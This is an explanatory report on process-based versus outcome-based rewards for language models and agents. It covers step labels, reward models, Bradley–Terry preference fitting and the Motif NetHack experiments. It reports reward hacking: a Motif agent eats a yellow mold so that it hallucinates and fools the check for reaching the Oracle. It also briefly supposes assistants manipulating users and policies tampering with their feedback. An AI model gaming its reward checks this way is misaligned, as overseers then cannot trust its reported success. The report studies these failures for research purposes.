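# Process-based and outcome-based rewards, and whether fine-grained AI feedback counts as process supervision

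## Rewards for steps and rewards for results

Process-based and outcome-based rewards are two ways of giving feedback to an AI system that works through a task in several steps. An outcome-based reward depends only on the final result, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a program passes its tests. A process-based reward depends on the individual steps. Researchers use both to train language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and to train agents (AI systems that take many actions in a row) for games, web tasks and robot control.

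Outcome feedback is usually cheaper to collect, because a computer can often check a final answer automatically. But a solution can pass that check by reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning, and when the answer is wrong, the check doesn't show where the mistake was made. Step feedback locates the mistake, but it requires someone who can tell a good step from a bad one. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, saw no simple way to automate this for mathematics, and collected about 800,000 step labels from people. The expense of human labeling is one reason to have another AI model judge the work instead. It is then less clear exactly what is being judged, and people use "process supervision" to mean rather different things.

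### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from the consequences of its actions. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts it with ordinary prediction. The learner has no fixed dataset, because its actions change what it sees next, and it aims for the highest total reward over the long run, which may mean giving up some reward now.

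The *state*, s, is the situation at a given moment. The learner often sees only part of the state, called the *observation*, o. An *action*, a, is one move. The *policy*, π, is the rule that assigns a probability π(a | s) to each possible action in each state; here the policy is the model that researchers are training. A *trajectory*, τ, is one complete run of states and actions. The *reward*, r, is a number that the policy receives after an action, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over a trajectory. Many formulations also multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

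These terms came from control problems and games, but they also apply to written reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats each line of a solution as an action and all the text so far as the observation. In a computer game, an action might be a key press and the observation the picture on the screen. A half-finished solution contains every step that produced it, whereas a single picture from a game usually does not show how the player got there.

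The *value function*, V(s), is the total future reward that the policy can expect from state s, whereas the reward is what the policy receives at the current step. If a task's only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, then, without discounting, V(s) is the probability that the policy will finish correctly from s. A stronger policy would have a higher V(s) from the same half-finished solution.

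A companion quantity, Q(s, a), is the total future reward to expect if the policy takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. The *advantage* is the difference between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average action in that state, and many training methods raise the probability of an action in proportion to its advantage. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which steps of a trajectory deserve credit or blame for its result. If an agent makes two hundred moves and only three of them matter, a single reward at the end does not identify those three.

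### Reward models

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result of a trajectory. A *process reward* is given for an intermediate step, but researchers disagree about what other conditions it must meet. Sometimes a short program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a stored one. Otherwise, researchers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to produce it.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of the field, write the two main types as functions. An outcome reward model (ORM) takes a problem p and a whole solution τ and returns one number, r = R(p, τ). A process reward model (PRM) returns a number for each step i, given the problem and the steps before it: r_i = R(p, τ_1 … τ_(i−1), τ_i). The usual training method is the same for both. Each example carries a label y of 1 or 0, the model outputs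 a score r between 0 and 1, and training minimises the penalty

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

When the label is 1, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

In this report, an ORM is a model that learns from labels on final results, and a PRM is a model that scores each intermediate step. In the version that Uesato and colleagues used, both models score every line, but their labels differ. The ORM's label on each line records whether the solution's final answer was right, while the PRM's label records whether the steps so far are correct. A policy that maximizes the ORM's score therefore picks lines that seem likely to end in the right answer, and a policy that maximizes the PRM's score picks lines that seem unlikely to introduce a mistake.

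That definition of a PRM is deliberately loose because the literature uses the term loosely. In their survey, Liu and colleagues find that some step labels record correctness, as above, while others record "value", the chance that a solution will reach the right answer from this step. Researchers commonly estimate that chance with a *Monte Carlo step label*, for which a model completes the solution many times from the given step and a program counts how often the answer is right. Liu and colleagues include both kinds under PRMs, but note that a logically correct step does not necessarily make success more likely.

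"Process" and "outcome" can also describe either the data used to train a reward model or the reward that a policy receives, and the two need not match. Lightman and colleagues say explicitly that they mean the data. They compare ways of training a reward model and do no reinforcement learning on the model that writes the solutions. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It defines process supervision as data with a reward for each step, and outcome supervision as data with only the total reward for each trajectory. Under these definitions, either kind of reward model can in principle learn from either kind of data.

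All four combinations exist in some form:

- Data on results, one score at the end. A program checks the final answer and nothing else happens. This is the plainest outcome-based training.
- Data on results, a score at every step. Monte Carlo labels work like this. Nobody ever reads a step, yet every step gets a number.
- Data on steps, one score at the end. Lightman and colleagues multiply a PRM's probabilities for the separate steps to get a single score for a complete solution, which they use to choose among many solutions. Three steps at 0.9 each give about 0.73.
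- Data on steps, a score at every step. In one of their training methods Uesato and colleagues sample many candidates for the next line, keep the one that the PRM scores highest, and continue from there.

The term "process-based" doesn't specify where a reward model's training signal comes from. A Monte Carlo PRM, for example, rewards individual steps but learns how to score them from final outcomes.

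### Scores from comparisons

Correct-or-incorrect labels suit arithmetic. For many other tasks it is easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either, and reward models for such tasks usually learn from comparisons. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden score r, and that a judge prefers item a to item b with probability

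P(a preferred to b) = exp r(a) / (exp r(a) + exp r(b))

Here a and b stand for any two items, not for actions. If their scores are equal, the probability is one half. If a's score is higher by 1, the probability is about 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, about 0.88. To fit the scores, a researcher collects many judgements and adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices the judge made. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) gives this as the way to build the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method used in much of the training of chat assistants. Human raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and the fitted score then serves as the reward.

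The formula depends only on the difference r(a) − r(b). Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so comparisons cannot determine which score should count as zero. This is harmless when the score only ranks finished answers. It matters more when a policy receives the score at every step of a run whose length can vary, because a constant bonus per step rewards longer runs and a constant penalty rewards stopping early. Anyone who turns such a score into a step reward has to choose the zero point on some other basis.

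The same mathematics works when a model makes the judgements instead of a person, which is called *AI feedback*. A researcher prompts a language model with an explanation of what to prefer, has it choose between the items in many pairs, and fits a reward model to the choices as before. The policy then trains against the fitted scores, so the language model doesn't have to be run at every step of training. This report calls any score from such a fit a *preference-derived reward*, whether people or a model made the comparisons. AI feedback can also take the form of direct labels. For some of their experiments, Lightman and colleagues used a large reward model instead of people to label the steps on which they trained smaller reward models.

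The kind of reward a model learns from comparisons depends on what is being compared. Comparisons between complete answers produce a score for complete answers, which makes the model an outcome reward model. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model judge which of two single observations from the middle of a task showed more progress towards a goal. The language model could also give no preference, which counts as half a vote for each observation when the reward function is fitted. The resulting function takes one observation and returns one number, so it can give a reward at any point in a game.

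### One solution and three sets of labels

A small constructed example shows how far apart these signals can be. Three boxes hold 4 pens each, and the owner gives away 2 pens. How many remain? The right answer is 10. A model writes:

1. "3 × 4 = 14"
2. "4 are given away, 14 − 4 = 10"
3. "the answer is 10"

The product in the first line is off by 2. The second line subtracts 2 too many because of a misreading of the problem. The errors cancel, so the final answer is right. The table shows three ways to label the solution; the chances in its bottom row are assumed.

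| Label | At the start | After line 1 | After line 2 | After line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: is the final answer right? | – | – | – | 1 |
| Are the steps so far correct? | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of finishing correctly | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The outcome label is 1, so a policy trained on it alone becomes more likely to write all three lines again, including the mistakes. Each step's correctness label is 0, because a solution that goes wrong in line 1 stays wrong whatever its final answer. Uesato and colleagues applied this rule by having annotators mark the first major mistake and counting every step from there on as incorrect.

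The bottom row shows the chance that the model reaches the correct answer. The model normally solves problems like this eight times in ten, so its chance starts at 0.8. After writing 14 in line 1, it usually subtracts 2 and answers 12, so its chance falls to 0.2, which covers the attempts where it notices the slip or happens to undo it. After line 2 it only has to copy out the number 10, so the chance is 1. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, this row is the value function, and the change from one column to the next is the advantage of the line in between. Line 2 gets the most credit, +0.8, even though it misreads the problem, while line 1 gets −0.6 and line 3 gets 0.

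The arithmetic behind that result is sound, because once the solution contained the number 14, subtracting 4 was the most useful step for reaching 10. But the result fails as an account of good reasoning. Real models produce solutions of this type, though not often in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues print one in which a model reaches the correct count of 12 face masks by claiming that there are "2 days in a day".

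Suppose an AI judge compares the text through line 1 with the text through line 2. If asked which is closer to the right answer, the judge will probably choose the text through line 2. If asked which contains sounder reasoning, it might well choose neither, or choose the text through line 1 because it has only one mistake. Both questions produce feedback on intermediate steps, but Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the answers would rank the two texts differently.

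### Four views of process supervision

Klissarov and colleagues described their rewards with the process-based label from the mathematics experiments. The question is whether fine-grained AI feedback of this kind, a score for each situation that an agent passes through, is process supervision, or whether that name requires something more. The literature contains four views of what the name means:

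- Process supervision means judging whether each step is correct, which is how Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues labelled their data.
- Any reward on intermediate states is process supervision, so long as the judge looks at situations from the whole trajectory and not just at its end, as in the usage of Klissarov and colleagues.
- Process supervision must not depend on results, a view that grew out of the case for process-based systems made in 2022 by Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit.
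- Step rewards and final rewards carry much the same information, since Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved that, under certain conditions on the data, learning from either is equally hard up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps, as *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises their theorem.

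## The view that process supervision means judging whether each step is correct

On the narrowest view, a reward is process supervision only if it rests on a judgment of the step itself, rather than a score for how well things are going. This view comes from two experiments on mathematics, one at DeepMind in November 2022 and one at OpenAI in May 2023, though neither fits the definition exactly. In both, people read a language model's solutions and marked where the solutions went wrong.

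### Grade-school problems, 2022

Uesato and colleagues measured two kinds of error in a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Final-answer error is the share of test problems that the model gets wrong. Reasoning error, which they call trace error, is the share of *correctly answered* problems whose solution still contains a wrong step, according to human annotators. They left wrong answers out of the second measure because a program can already detect those.

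Their simplest process-based method was fine-tuning the model to reproduce the worked solutions in GSM8K. Their most outcome-based method started with the same base model and put five worked examples in its prompt. The model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, a program discarded those with the wrong final answer, and the researchers trained the model on the rest and repeated the cycle. The five examples were the only human-written solutions this method used.

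They also trained both kinds of reward model. They trained the ORM on 96 sampled solutions per problem, which a program could label. For the PRM, annotators marked 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, which gave 9,856 step labels. Because that dataset was small for a model of this size, the researchers started the PRM from the finished ORM instead of the base model. They used the reward models to choose among 96 finished solutions at test time and to select material for further training, with the ORM selecting whole solutions and the PRM selecting single lines.

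| How the model was trained | How one of 96 solutions was chosen | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final-answer training | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final-answer training | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples, then training against the ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
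| Imitation, then training against the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then training against the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The top two rows show the best-known result. Imitation and final-answer training produced nearly the same final-answer error, although imitation used hundreds of tokens of human-written text per problem and final-answer training used between one and four. But the model trained only on final answers reached right answers through faulty steps almost twice as often, with a reasoning error of 19.8% compared with 11.4% for imitation.

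The reasoning figures are noisy, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. They had two people rate each of 200 correctly answered solutions per model and averaged the results. The two figures become 4.8% and 7.9% if both raters must agree that a solution contains a mistake, and 18.0% and 31.7% if one rater is enough. The raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but most of the solutions were fine, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), was only 0.34. On the training data, where annotators had to find the first mistake, kappa was 0.915.

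The researchers say this is because a solution with a wrong answer usually has one clear mistake, while a flaw behind a right answer can be a matter of opinion. This is awkward for the correctness view, because right answers with wrong steps are the cases where a step label can override the outcome label, and people agree least about whether a step is wrong in those cases.

A second problem with using the top two rows as evidence about step judgements is that nobody judged any steps in them. Imitation gives a model good steps to copy. The direct test uses the same imitation model and lets either the ORM or the PRM choose its solutions. Final-answer error was 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM, and reasoning error was 4.4% and 3.5%. With 200 solutions checked per model, the difference in reasoning error is about two solutions.

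The ORM may have done so well without step labels because its scores tracked the correctness of each step anyway. Uesato and colleagues found that its line-by-line scores matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Part of this gap is to be expected. Suppose a ten-line solution goes wrong in line 8 and ends in a wrong answer. The outcome label marks lines 1 to 7 as failures too, but a model can't predict the mistake from the first three sound lines. The pattern also held on the last line, where the two kinds of label differ only if the answer is right and the reasoning is not, so this can't explain the whole gap. The researchers suspect that it is easier for a model to learn to recognize a sound line than to work out the answer internally and compare it with the solution's.

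Training against the ORM brought a similar benefit. Among models that started from five examples and used the ORM to choose solutions, reasoning error was 12.4% after training only on whether the answer was correct and 5.5% after training against the ORM's scores. The paper concludes that low reasoning error requires either process-based feedback or a reward model that emulates it. So a model can learn to do something like judging steps even if no one has given it judgements of steps.

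Uesato and colleagues did not expect this to hold everywhere. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so outcome labels contain much information about the steps. In other domains, bad behaviour may help produce a good result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. They also thought that judging actions one at a time would reduce a policy's incentive to tamper with its own feedback, though this cannot be tested on GSM8K.

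### 800,000 step labels, 2023

Lightman and colleagues asked much the same question with a stronger base model (GPT-4, before any training on human preferences), harder problems and far more labels. Their problems came from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

For most of the project, labellers read each solution from the top and stopped at the first bad step. Lightman and colleagues say that stopping there keeps the comparison with outcome labels simple. If a solution is entirely correct, both kinds of label give the same information. If it isn't, both show that it contains a mistake, and the step labels also show where the first one is. They say it also keeps the amount of labelling work similar, since without an answer key labellers can only tell whether a solution is right by looking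 for its first mistake.

A PRM trained on such data is in effect a model of where the first mistake falls. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write this out. Let p_t be the model's probability that step t is correct, given everything before it. Then

P(first mistake at step j) = p_1 × … × p_(j−1) × (1 − p_j)

P(no mistake in T steps) = p_1 × … × p_T

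If a solution has three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 of being correct, the first mistake is at step 1 with probability 0.1, at step 2 with probability 0.36 and at step 3 with probability 0.108. The probability of no mistake is the product of the three step probabilities, 0.432, which Lightman and colleagues used as the score for the whole solution. They note that this score is slightly biased against long solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 each score 0.82, and twenty score 0.67.

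They then tested each reward model by *best-of-N selection*. The generator, the model that writes the solutions, produced up to 1,860 attempts at each of 500 test problems. The reward model scored every attempt, and a program checked the final answer of the highest-scoring one. The PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of problems and the ORM's on 72.4%. Taking the most common answer was right on 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of attempts. The PRM also beat the ORM on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, by 72.9% to 63.8%.

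Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled comparison. They trained the ORM on 100 random solutions per problem, a dataset about ten times as large as the PRM's and with no overlap. They also selected hard cases for the PRM's dataset. In ten rounds, they ranked new solutions with the current PRM, sent labellers the highest-scoring ones that had reached a wrong final answer, and retrained the PRM on the labels. Each of these solutions was certain to contain an error that the PRM had missed. In a smaller simulation, they estimated that each label on a solution chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

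The test is also limited because it checks only final answers, so the 78.2% measures how well step labels help to find correct answers. It does not measure reasoning error, on which the 2022 study had found the largest differences.

Later comparisons with PRM800K have found smaller gains. In *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024) sampled 240 solutions per problem from each of two 7-billion-parameter generators, on the same 500 problems, and weighted the vote with reward models. A PRM trained on the human labels reached 43.2% and 55.2%, against 43.0% and 55.0% for an ORM. With eight solutions from a more recent generator, *SCAN* (2025) reports 87.6% on MATH for a PRM trained on PRM800K and 87.3% for a plain majority vote. The human labels describe GPT-4's mistakes and may transfer poorly to models that make different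 ones. Still, the lead of nearly six points in the original study seems specific to that setup rather than a general measure of what step labels are worth.

Lightman and colleagues did no reinforcement learning on the generator. They only fine-tuned it once, on solutions filtered by final answer, to make it write one step per line. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), nonetheless describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and says that process supervision directly trains the model to produce a chain of thought that people endorse. That is a reasonable hope for training a policy against such a PRM, but the experiment did not try it. Uesato and colleagues had tried it the year before, with the results in the last row of the table above. Among more recent results with small models, *Reward Granularity in RLVR*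 (2026) reports 63.7% accuracy on GSM8K after training on process rewards alone, against 53.8% after training on outcome rewards alone.

### A reward model in place of the labellers

Lightman and colleagues needed several sets of labels on the same solutions for a fair comparison, and human labels would have cost too much. They therefore used their large PRM to label the solutions and trained much smaller reward models on those labels. The small models were similar in design to GPT-4 but were pretrained with about 200 times less compute.

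A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per training problem, and the large PRM read every step. If it gave a step more than a 20% chance of being bad, the step counted as wrong. (The threshold was below one half because the large PRM was a little too generous.) The researchers then made three training sets from identical solutions:

- Step labels from the large PRM, up to the first wrong step.
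- One label per solution from the large PRM, which was "correct" only if every step had passed.
- One label per solution from a program that checked the final answer.

The three sets differ on the constructed pens example, in which "3 × 4 = 14" and a later misreading cancel out. The first set would mark line 1 as wrong and stop there, assuming the large PRM detects the error. The second would mark the whole solution as wrong without indicating where the error is. The third would mark the solution as right.

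When each small reward model chose among 500 solutions per problem, the one trained on step labels chose correct answers most often at every dataset size. With 200 labelled solutions per problem, the model trained on one label per solution from the large PRM came second, and the one trained on final answers came last. A program checked the chosen answers, so a small model could not come first merely by reproducing the large PRM's labels.

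The comparison separates two benefits that people often conflate. The gap between the second and third sets comes from having a judge read the reasoning, and the gap between the first and second comes from also reporting where the mistake is. Lightman and colleagues called the second and third sets both outcome supervision, and considered the second the more relevant baseline because MATH probably overstates how often a wrong argument reaches a right answer.

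In the second set, a judge assessed the correctness of every step, yet the result was still called "outcome supervision". So in the study that made the term "process supervision" popular, judging steps was not enough, and the labels also had to be attached to the steps. A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had made nearly the opposite point, that labels on steps can be either process-based or outcome-based, because a person rating intermediate steps may be assessing them directly or deferring to how they turned out. A full statement of the correctness view needs to specify both what the label is attached to, as in the first study, and what the judge bases it on, as in Uesato and colleagues' paper.

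All the "process supervision" in the controlled experiment was AI feedback, though from a model that had learned from people's labels. Gadetsky and colleagues have since trained a PRM with no step labels and no answer key, using only the probabilities that an ordinary language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" markers after each step. Nothing in the correctness view obviously rules out either method. The view restricts only what is judged, and a model can judge that as well or as badly as a person can. So if Klissarov and colleagues' rewards don't count as process supervision, it can't be because a language model did the judging.

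### What makes a step correct

The view depends on the word "correct", and the two experiments did not use it in the same way.

Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked for the first "major mistake". A step counted as one if its information was wrong or if it made the correct solution unreachable "without undoing that step". Suppose a model solving the pens problem correctly finds that there are 12 pens at the start and then writes "12 + 2 = 14". The arithmetic is correct, but the owner gave 2 pens away, so a solution that builds on this line will get the wrong answer unless it takes the line back. Even in the first experiment, then, the labels depended in a weak sense on the solution's prospects. Annotators had to judge whether a step must be undone to reach the correct solution, though they did not have to estimate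 how likely the model was to succeed.

The instructions for PRM800K asked labellers to judge more than correctness. According to Lightman and colleagues, a step was acceptable if it was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. Labellers marked an acceptable step "positive" if it also made progress towards the solution and "neutral" if it didn't. They marked every other step "negative", so a true statement could be labelled negative for being unreasonable or too hard to check. Labellers also saw the right final answer (though no reference solution), so when a solution reached a different answer, they knew that it contained a mistake before they had found one.

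Whether a step makes progress depends on the prospects of solving the problem from there. But requiring progress made little difference to the results. When the researchers counted neutral steps as good, so that a step needed only to be acceptable, they got the 78.2%. When they counted neutral steps as bad, so that every step had to make progress, they got 77.4%, which is four fewer problems out of 500.

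Two years after the first experiment, Feng and colleagues remarked that nobody had formally defined step correctness, and proposed two axioms. If every step of a solution is correct, its final answer is right. If any step is incorrect, its final answer is wrong. From these they derive that a step is correct if at least one solution with the right answer contains it, together with the steps before it, and is incorrect otherwise. In symbols, the reward for step t is

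r(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1)) = 1 if σ(x_1 … x_t) > 0, and 0 otherwise

where σ is the distribution of the generator's solutions that reach the right answer.

This definition is tidy, but it leaves out much of what the experiments studied. The second axiom implies that a solution with a right answer cannot contain an incorrect step, so the reasoning error that Uesato and colleagues measured would always be zero. All three lines of the faulty pens solution would count as correct. The definition is also very lenient when read literally, because a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to most continuations, including "wait, that's wrong" followed by a fresh attempt.

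The axioms also don't quite settle where a mistake lies. If every possible solution fails after a certain first step, one could call that step incorrect, or one could call it correct and every possible second step incorrect. Either labelling satisfies both axioms. Feng and colleagues sensibly choose the first, but that choice is a further assumption. It also means judging the step by its prospects, since the only thing wrong with the step is that no correct solution can follow it.

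Recent papers have adopted several different definitions:

- In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a step is erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Later steps inherit the error, so the label belongs to the solution so far and not to the isolated step.
- *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) models the moment at which a solution enters a "wrong state", from which it can no longer reach the right answer.
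- *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be right, given the solution so far.

Researchers call the resulting models PRMs in each case, and Liu and colleagues found the same loose usage in their survey. In footnotes, Gadetsky and colleagues distinguish their own PRM, which scores correctness, from PRMs that behave like value functions. They also explain that correctness becomes ambiguous after the first mistake, so they too stop at that point.

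Two cases show how the definitions differ. The first is the step "3 × 4 = 14" in the pens problem, after which the model has an assumed 0.2 chance of finishing correctly. The second is a correct first line of a harder proof, from which this model completes the proof only one time in ten.

| A step is bad if … | "3 × 4 = 14" | Sound line, hard route |
|---|---|---|
| it is false or does not follow | Bad | Good |
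| it is false, or the solution must undo it | Bad | Good |
| no solution with the right answer contains it | Good | Good |
| success from here is unlikely | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The first two definitions usually agree, and they are what most people mean by checking someone's reasoning. The last is a value function, and it ranks the sound line below the false one. The third uses only final answers, so although it looks like a definition of correctness, it is a value function with every positive value rounded up to 1.

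The difference affects how a PRM's step scores should be combined, and someone who doesn't know which kind of PRM they are using can easily combine them in the wrong way. Multiplying the scores makes sense if each is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones were. It makes little sense if the scores are values. If a model's chance of success after each of three good steps is 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the product is 0.4, even though success is certain after the third step. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, multiplication did consistently badly for PRMs trained with automatic labels to estimate values, but was comparable to taking the lowest step score for the PRM trained on PRM800K.

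Judging steps only by correctness has a practical weakness, because it doesn't account for whether the model can finish the solution from there. When Uesato and colleagues used the PRM at test time to choose the next line at each step, instead of choosing among finished solutions, final-answer error rose by about one percentage point. In the failures that the first author examined, the model often reached a step where none of the 96 candidate lines was a valid continuation. Feng and colleagues also got no improvement from guiding generation by step correctness, which they attribute to its ignoring how likely the generator is to succeed from each point. A value function may therefore be better for guiding a search.

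So the correctness view can exclude value functions only if it uses the strict definition, that a step is bad when it is false or does not follow. This works for mathematics, where a line of a solution can be true or false, but not for most actions in a game or on a web page. Pressing a key to walk left is neither true nor false, and it doesn't follow from the previous key press. Uesato and colleagues did intend their distinction to cover any sequence of actions, with feedback based either on each action individually or on the results. But unless a move in a game breaks a rule, it is hard to see what could make it a mistake other than its results.

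## The view that any reward on intermediate states is process supervision

Judging whether a situation in a game is promising is often easier than judging whether the last key press was right. A broader view of process supervision accepts judgements of situations, provided the situations come from throughout the trajectory and not only its end. The rewards that Klissarov and colleagues called process-based in October 2024 fit this description. They came from a method Klissarov had published with other co-authors a year earlier.

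### Rewards from on-screen messages

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a computer game in which the player explores a dungeon, collects items and fights monsters. The game generates a new dungeon for every playthrough, or episode. It prints a short message, such as "You kill the newt!" or "It's solid stone.", on about 10 to 20% of screens. Their method, Motif, turns these messages into a reward in three phases.

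In the first phase, the researchers collected about 10 million observations from an existing agent at different stages of its training, drew 500,000 pairs from them, and had Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, compare the two messages in each pair. They prompted the model to recall what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages, and say which, if either, was more likely to mean progress towards the goal of the game. The standard prompt included a hint to prefer agents that raise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs.

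The dataset contains no actions, so Llama was not shown which key the player had pressed before a message appeared. The action can sometimes be inferred from the message, as with "The door opens," but not from a message like "You hear someone counting money."

In the second phase, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to Llama's choices. This model takes only the message as input and returns one number, so any two screens without a message get the same raw score.

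In the third phase, an agent trains by reinforcement learning on an adjusted version of that number. Since comparisons leave the zero point open, the researchers had to choose one. They subtracted the mean score, divided by the standard deviation, and replaced every score below the median with zero. They also divided the reward by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the episode:

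r_int(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

Here r(m) is the score of message m, N(m) is the repeat count and ε is the median score. A message that earns 1 the first time earns 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third.

The division prevents the agent from collecting the same reward forever. Without it, agents fell into endless loops. Llama rated messages about armour and weapons highly, which is sensible for NetHack, but in this version of the game the agent had no action for using such items and kept pursuing goals it could not achieve.

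The cut-off at the median reduces noise from Llama's mistakes but also removes information. Several of the lowest-scoring messages follow obvious blunders, such as kicking the player's kitten. After the cut-off, these messages earn zero, the same as dull ones. The reward can therefore withhold a bonus for a blunder but cannot penalise it, whereas the people who labelled mathematics solutions were mainly looking for mistakes.

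### What the agents learned

An agent trained only on the message reward finished with a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both scored higher still.

On other tasks, the agent is rewarded only for reaching a certain place. Agents trained on the task reward alone never reached the third or fourth dungeon level, and neither did agents given an added bonus for unfamiliar observations. Motif made significant progress on both tasks. On the easier task of reaching the second level, it learned faster than the agent with the novelty bonus, but its final performance was lower.

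The researchers also ran a version that gave every message a reward of 1, without any judgements from Llama. It was not competitive with the full method, so the gains did not come merely from drawing the agent's attention to messages.

The agents also played differently. The one trained on the score rushed down the stairs, because deeper levels earn more points, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The one trained on messages killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Killing the agent's own pet also earns points, though few human players would consider that a good reason to do it. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99% of cases, and the one trained on messages did so in 33%, with a wide spread between runs.

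Klissarov and colleagues attribute much of Motif's success to what they call anticipatory rewards. "The door opens" was among the highest-scoring messages, although an open door is useful only for what may lie behind it. A typical novelty bonus rewards the agent when it reaches something new, and the agent must then work out which earlier actions led there. Motif rewards the agent when it opens the door, which the researchers note makes the reward resemble a value function.

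The prompt can change which later outcomes the reward encourages. When the prompt told Llama to prefer gold and avoid combat, the fitted reward rose for messages about gold and doors, and the resulting agent collected 106% more gold than one trained with a prompt that stated no preference. A prompt favouring combat led to 150% more kills, and one favouring descent led to 17% more descents. The combat prompt also had the side effect of rewarding attacks on the pet.

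### Hallucinating the oracle

The hardest task gives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level in one branch of the dungeon. According to Klissarov and colleagues, no earlier agent had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. Motif, trained on both the message reward and the task reward, succeeded about 30% of the time, but the researchers watched it play and found that it almost never left the first level.

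The agent had learned to do the following:

1. Survive, often for thousands of turns, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which makes the character hallucinate.
3. Find another monster and stay close to it without attacking, even if it attacks.
4. Wait. A hallucinating character sees monsters in changing disguises, and eventually this one looks like the Oracle.

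The program that checks for success tests only whether a nearby character appears to be the Oracle, so it declared the task complete.

Here the agent exploited a flaw in the check for the task reward, which is an outcome reward. The message reward helped it reach that flaw, and an agent trained on the task reward alone never found the trick. Klissarov and colleagues argue that the message reward gave the agent new abilities, which it then used to exploit the task reward. The weights also encouraged the exploit. The task reward had a weight of 10 and the message reward a weight of 0.1, so finding the Oracle earned 5,000 times as much as a new message with a score of 1.

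The researchers use the term *misalignment by composition* for cases where two rewards each lead to aligned behaviour separately but lead to misaligned behaviour when an agent optimises their sum. The task reward may not fit this definition, because the agent trained on it alone learned nothing useful on this task, so nobody knows what it would have done with more skill. When the researchers changed the check so that success counted only if the character was not hallucinating, Motif could still solve the task, though less often.

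A small change to Llama's prompt also eliminated the trick. The new prompt replaced "description" with "message" and "progress" towards the goal with "improvement", and it included an invitation to comment on uncertainty. The agent trained with the resulting reward went down the dungeon and found the real Oracle. On the score task, performance did not differ significantly between the two prompts.

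This makes it hard to claim that step rewards in general make an agent safer or less safe. The same judge rewarded both agents for intermediate states, and both received the same task reward. Only one agent cheated, because of a difference in wording that most people would consider trivial.

### The same method in four domains

In the 2024 paper, Klissarov and colleagues asked how best to get useful behaviour out of a language model that has had no training on the task. They used four domains: five difficult tasks on simulated web pages, the word game Wordle, NetHack, and a simulated robot arm that has to do things like open a drawer. Llama 3 judged the text and PaliGemma, a small model that reads images, judged pictures of the robot. They compared four ways of obtaining a reward:

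- Preferences between pairs of observations, as in Motif.
- Direct scores, for which the model reads an observation and writes a number from 0 to 5.
- Code, for which the model writes a program that computes the reward from features of the observation.
- Embeddings, which measure how similar the model's internal representation of an observation is to its representation of the goal.

The agents trained on these rewards without any reward from the task. Only preferences worked in all four domains. Direct scores did nearly as well on the web tasks, which are short, but fell far behind on NetHack. Embeddings did worst overall.

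With camera images from the robot tasks, programs written by GPT-4o led to 79% success when the prompt included an expert demonstration and 0% when it did not. PaliGemma's preferences led to 72% success without a demonstration.

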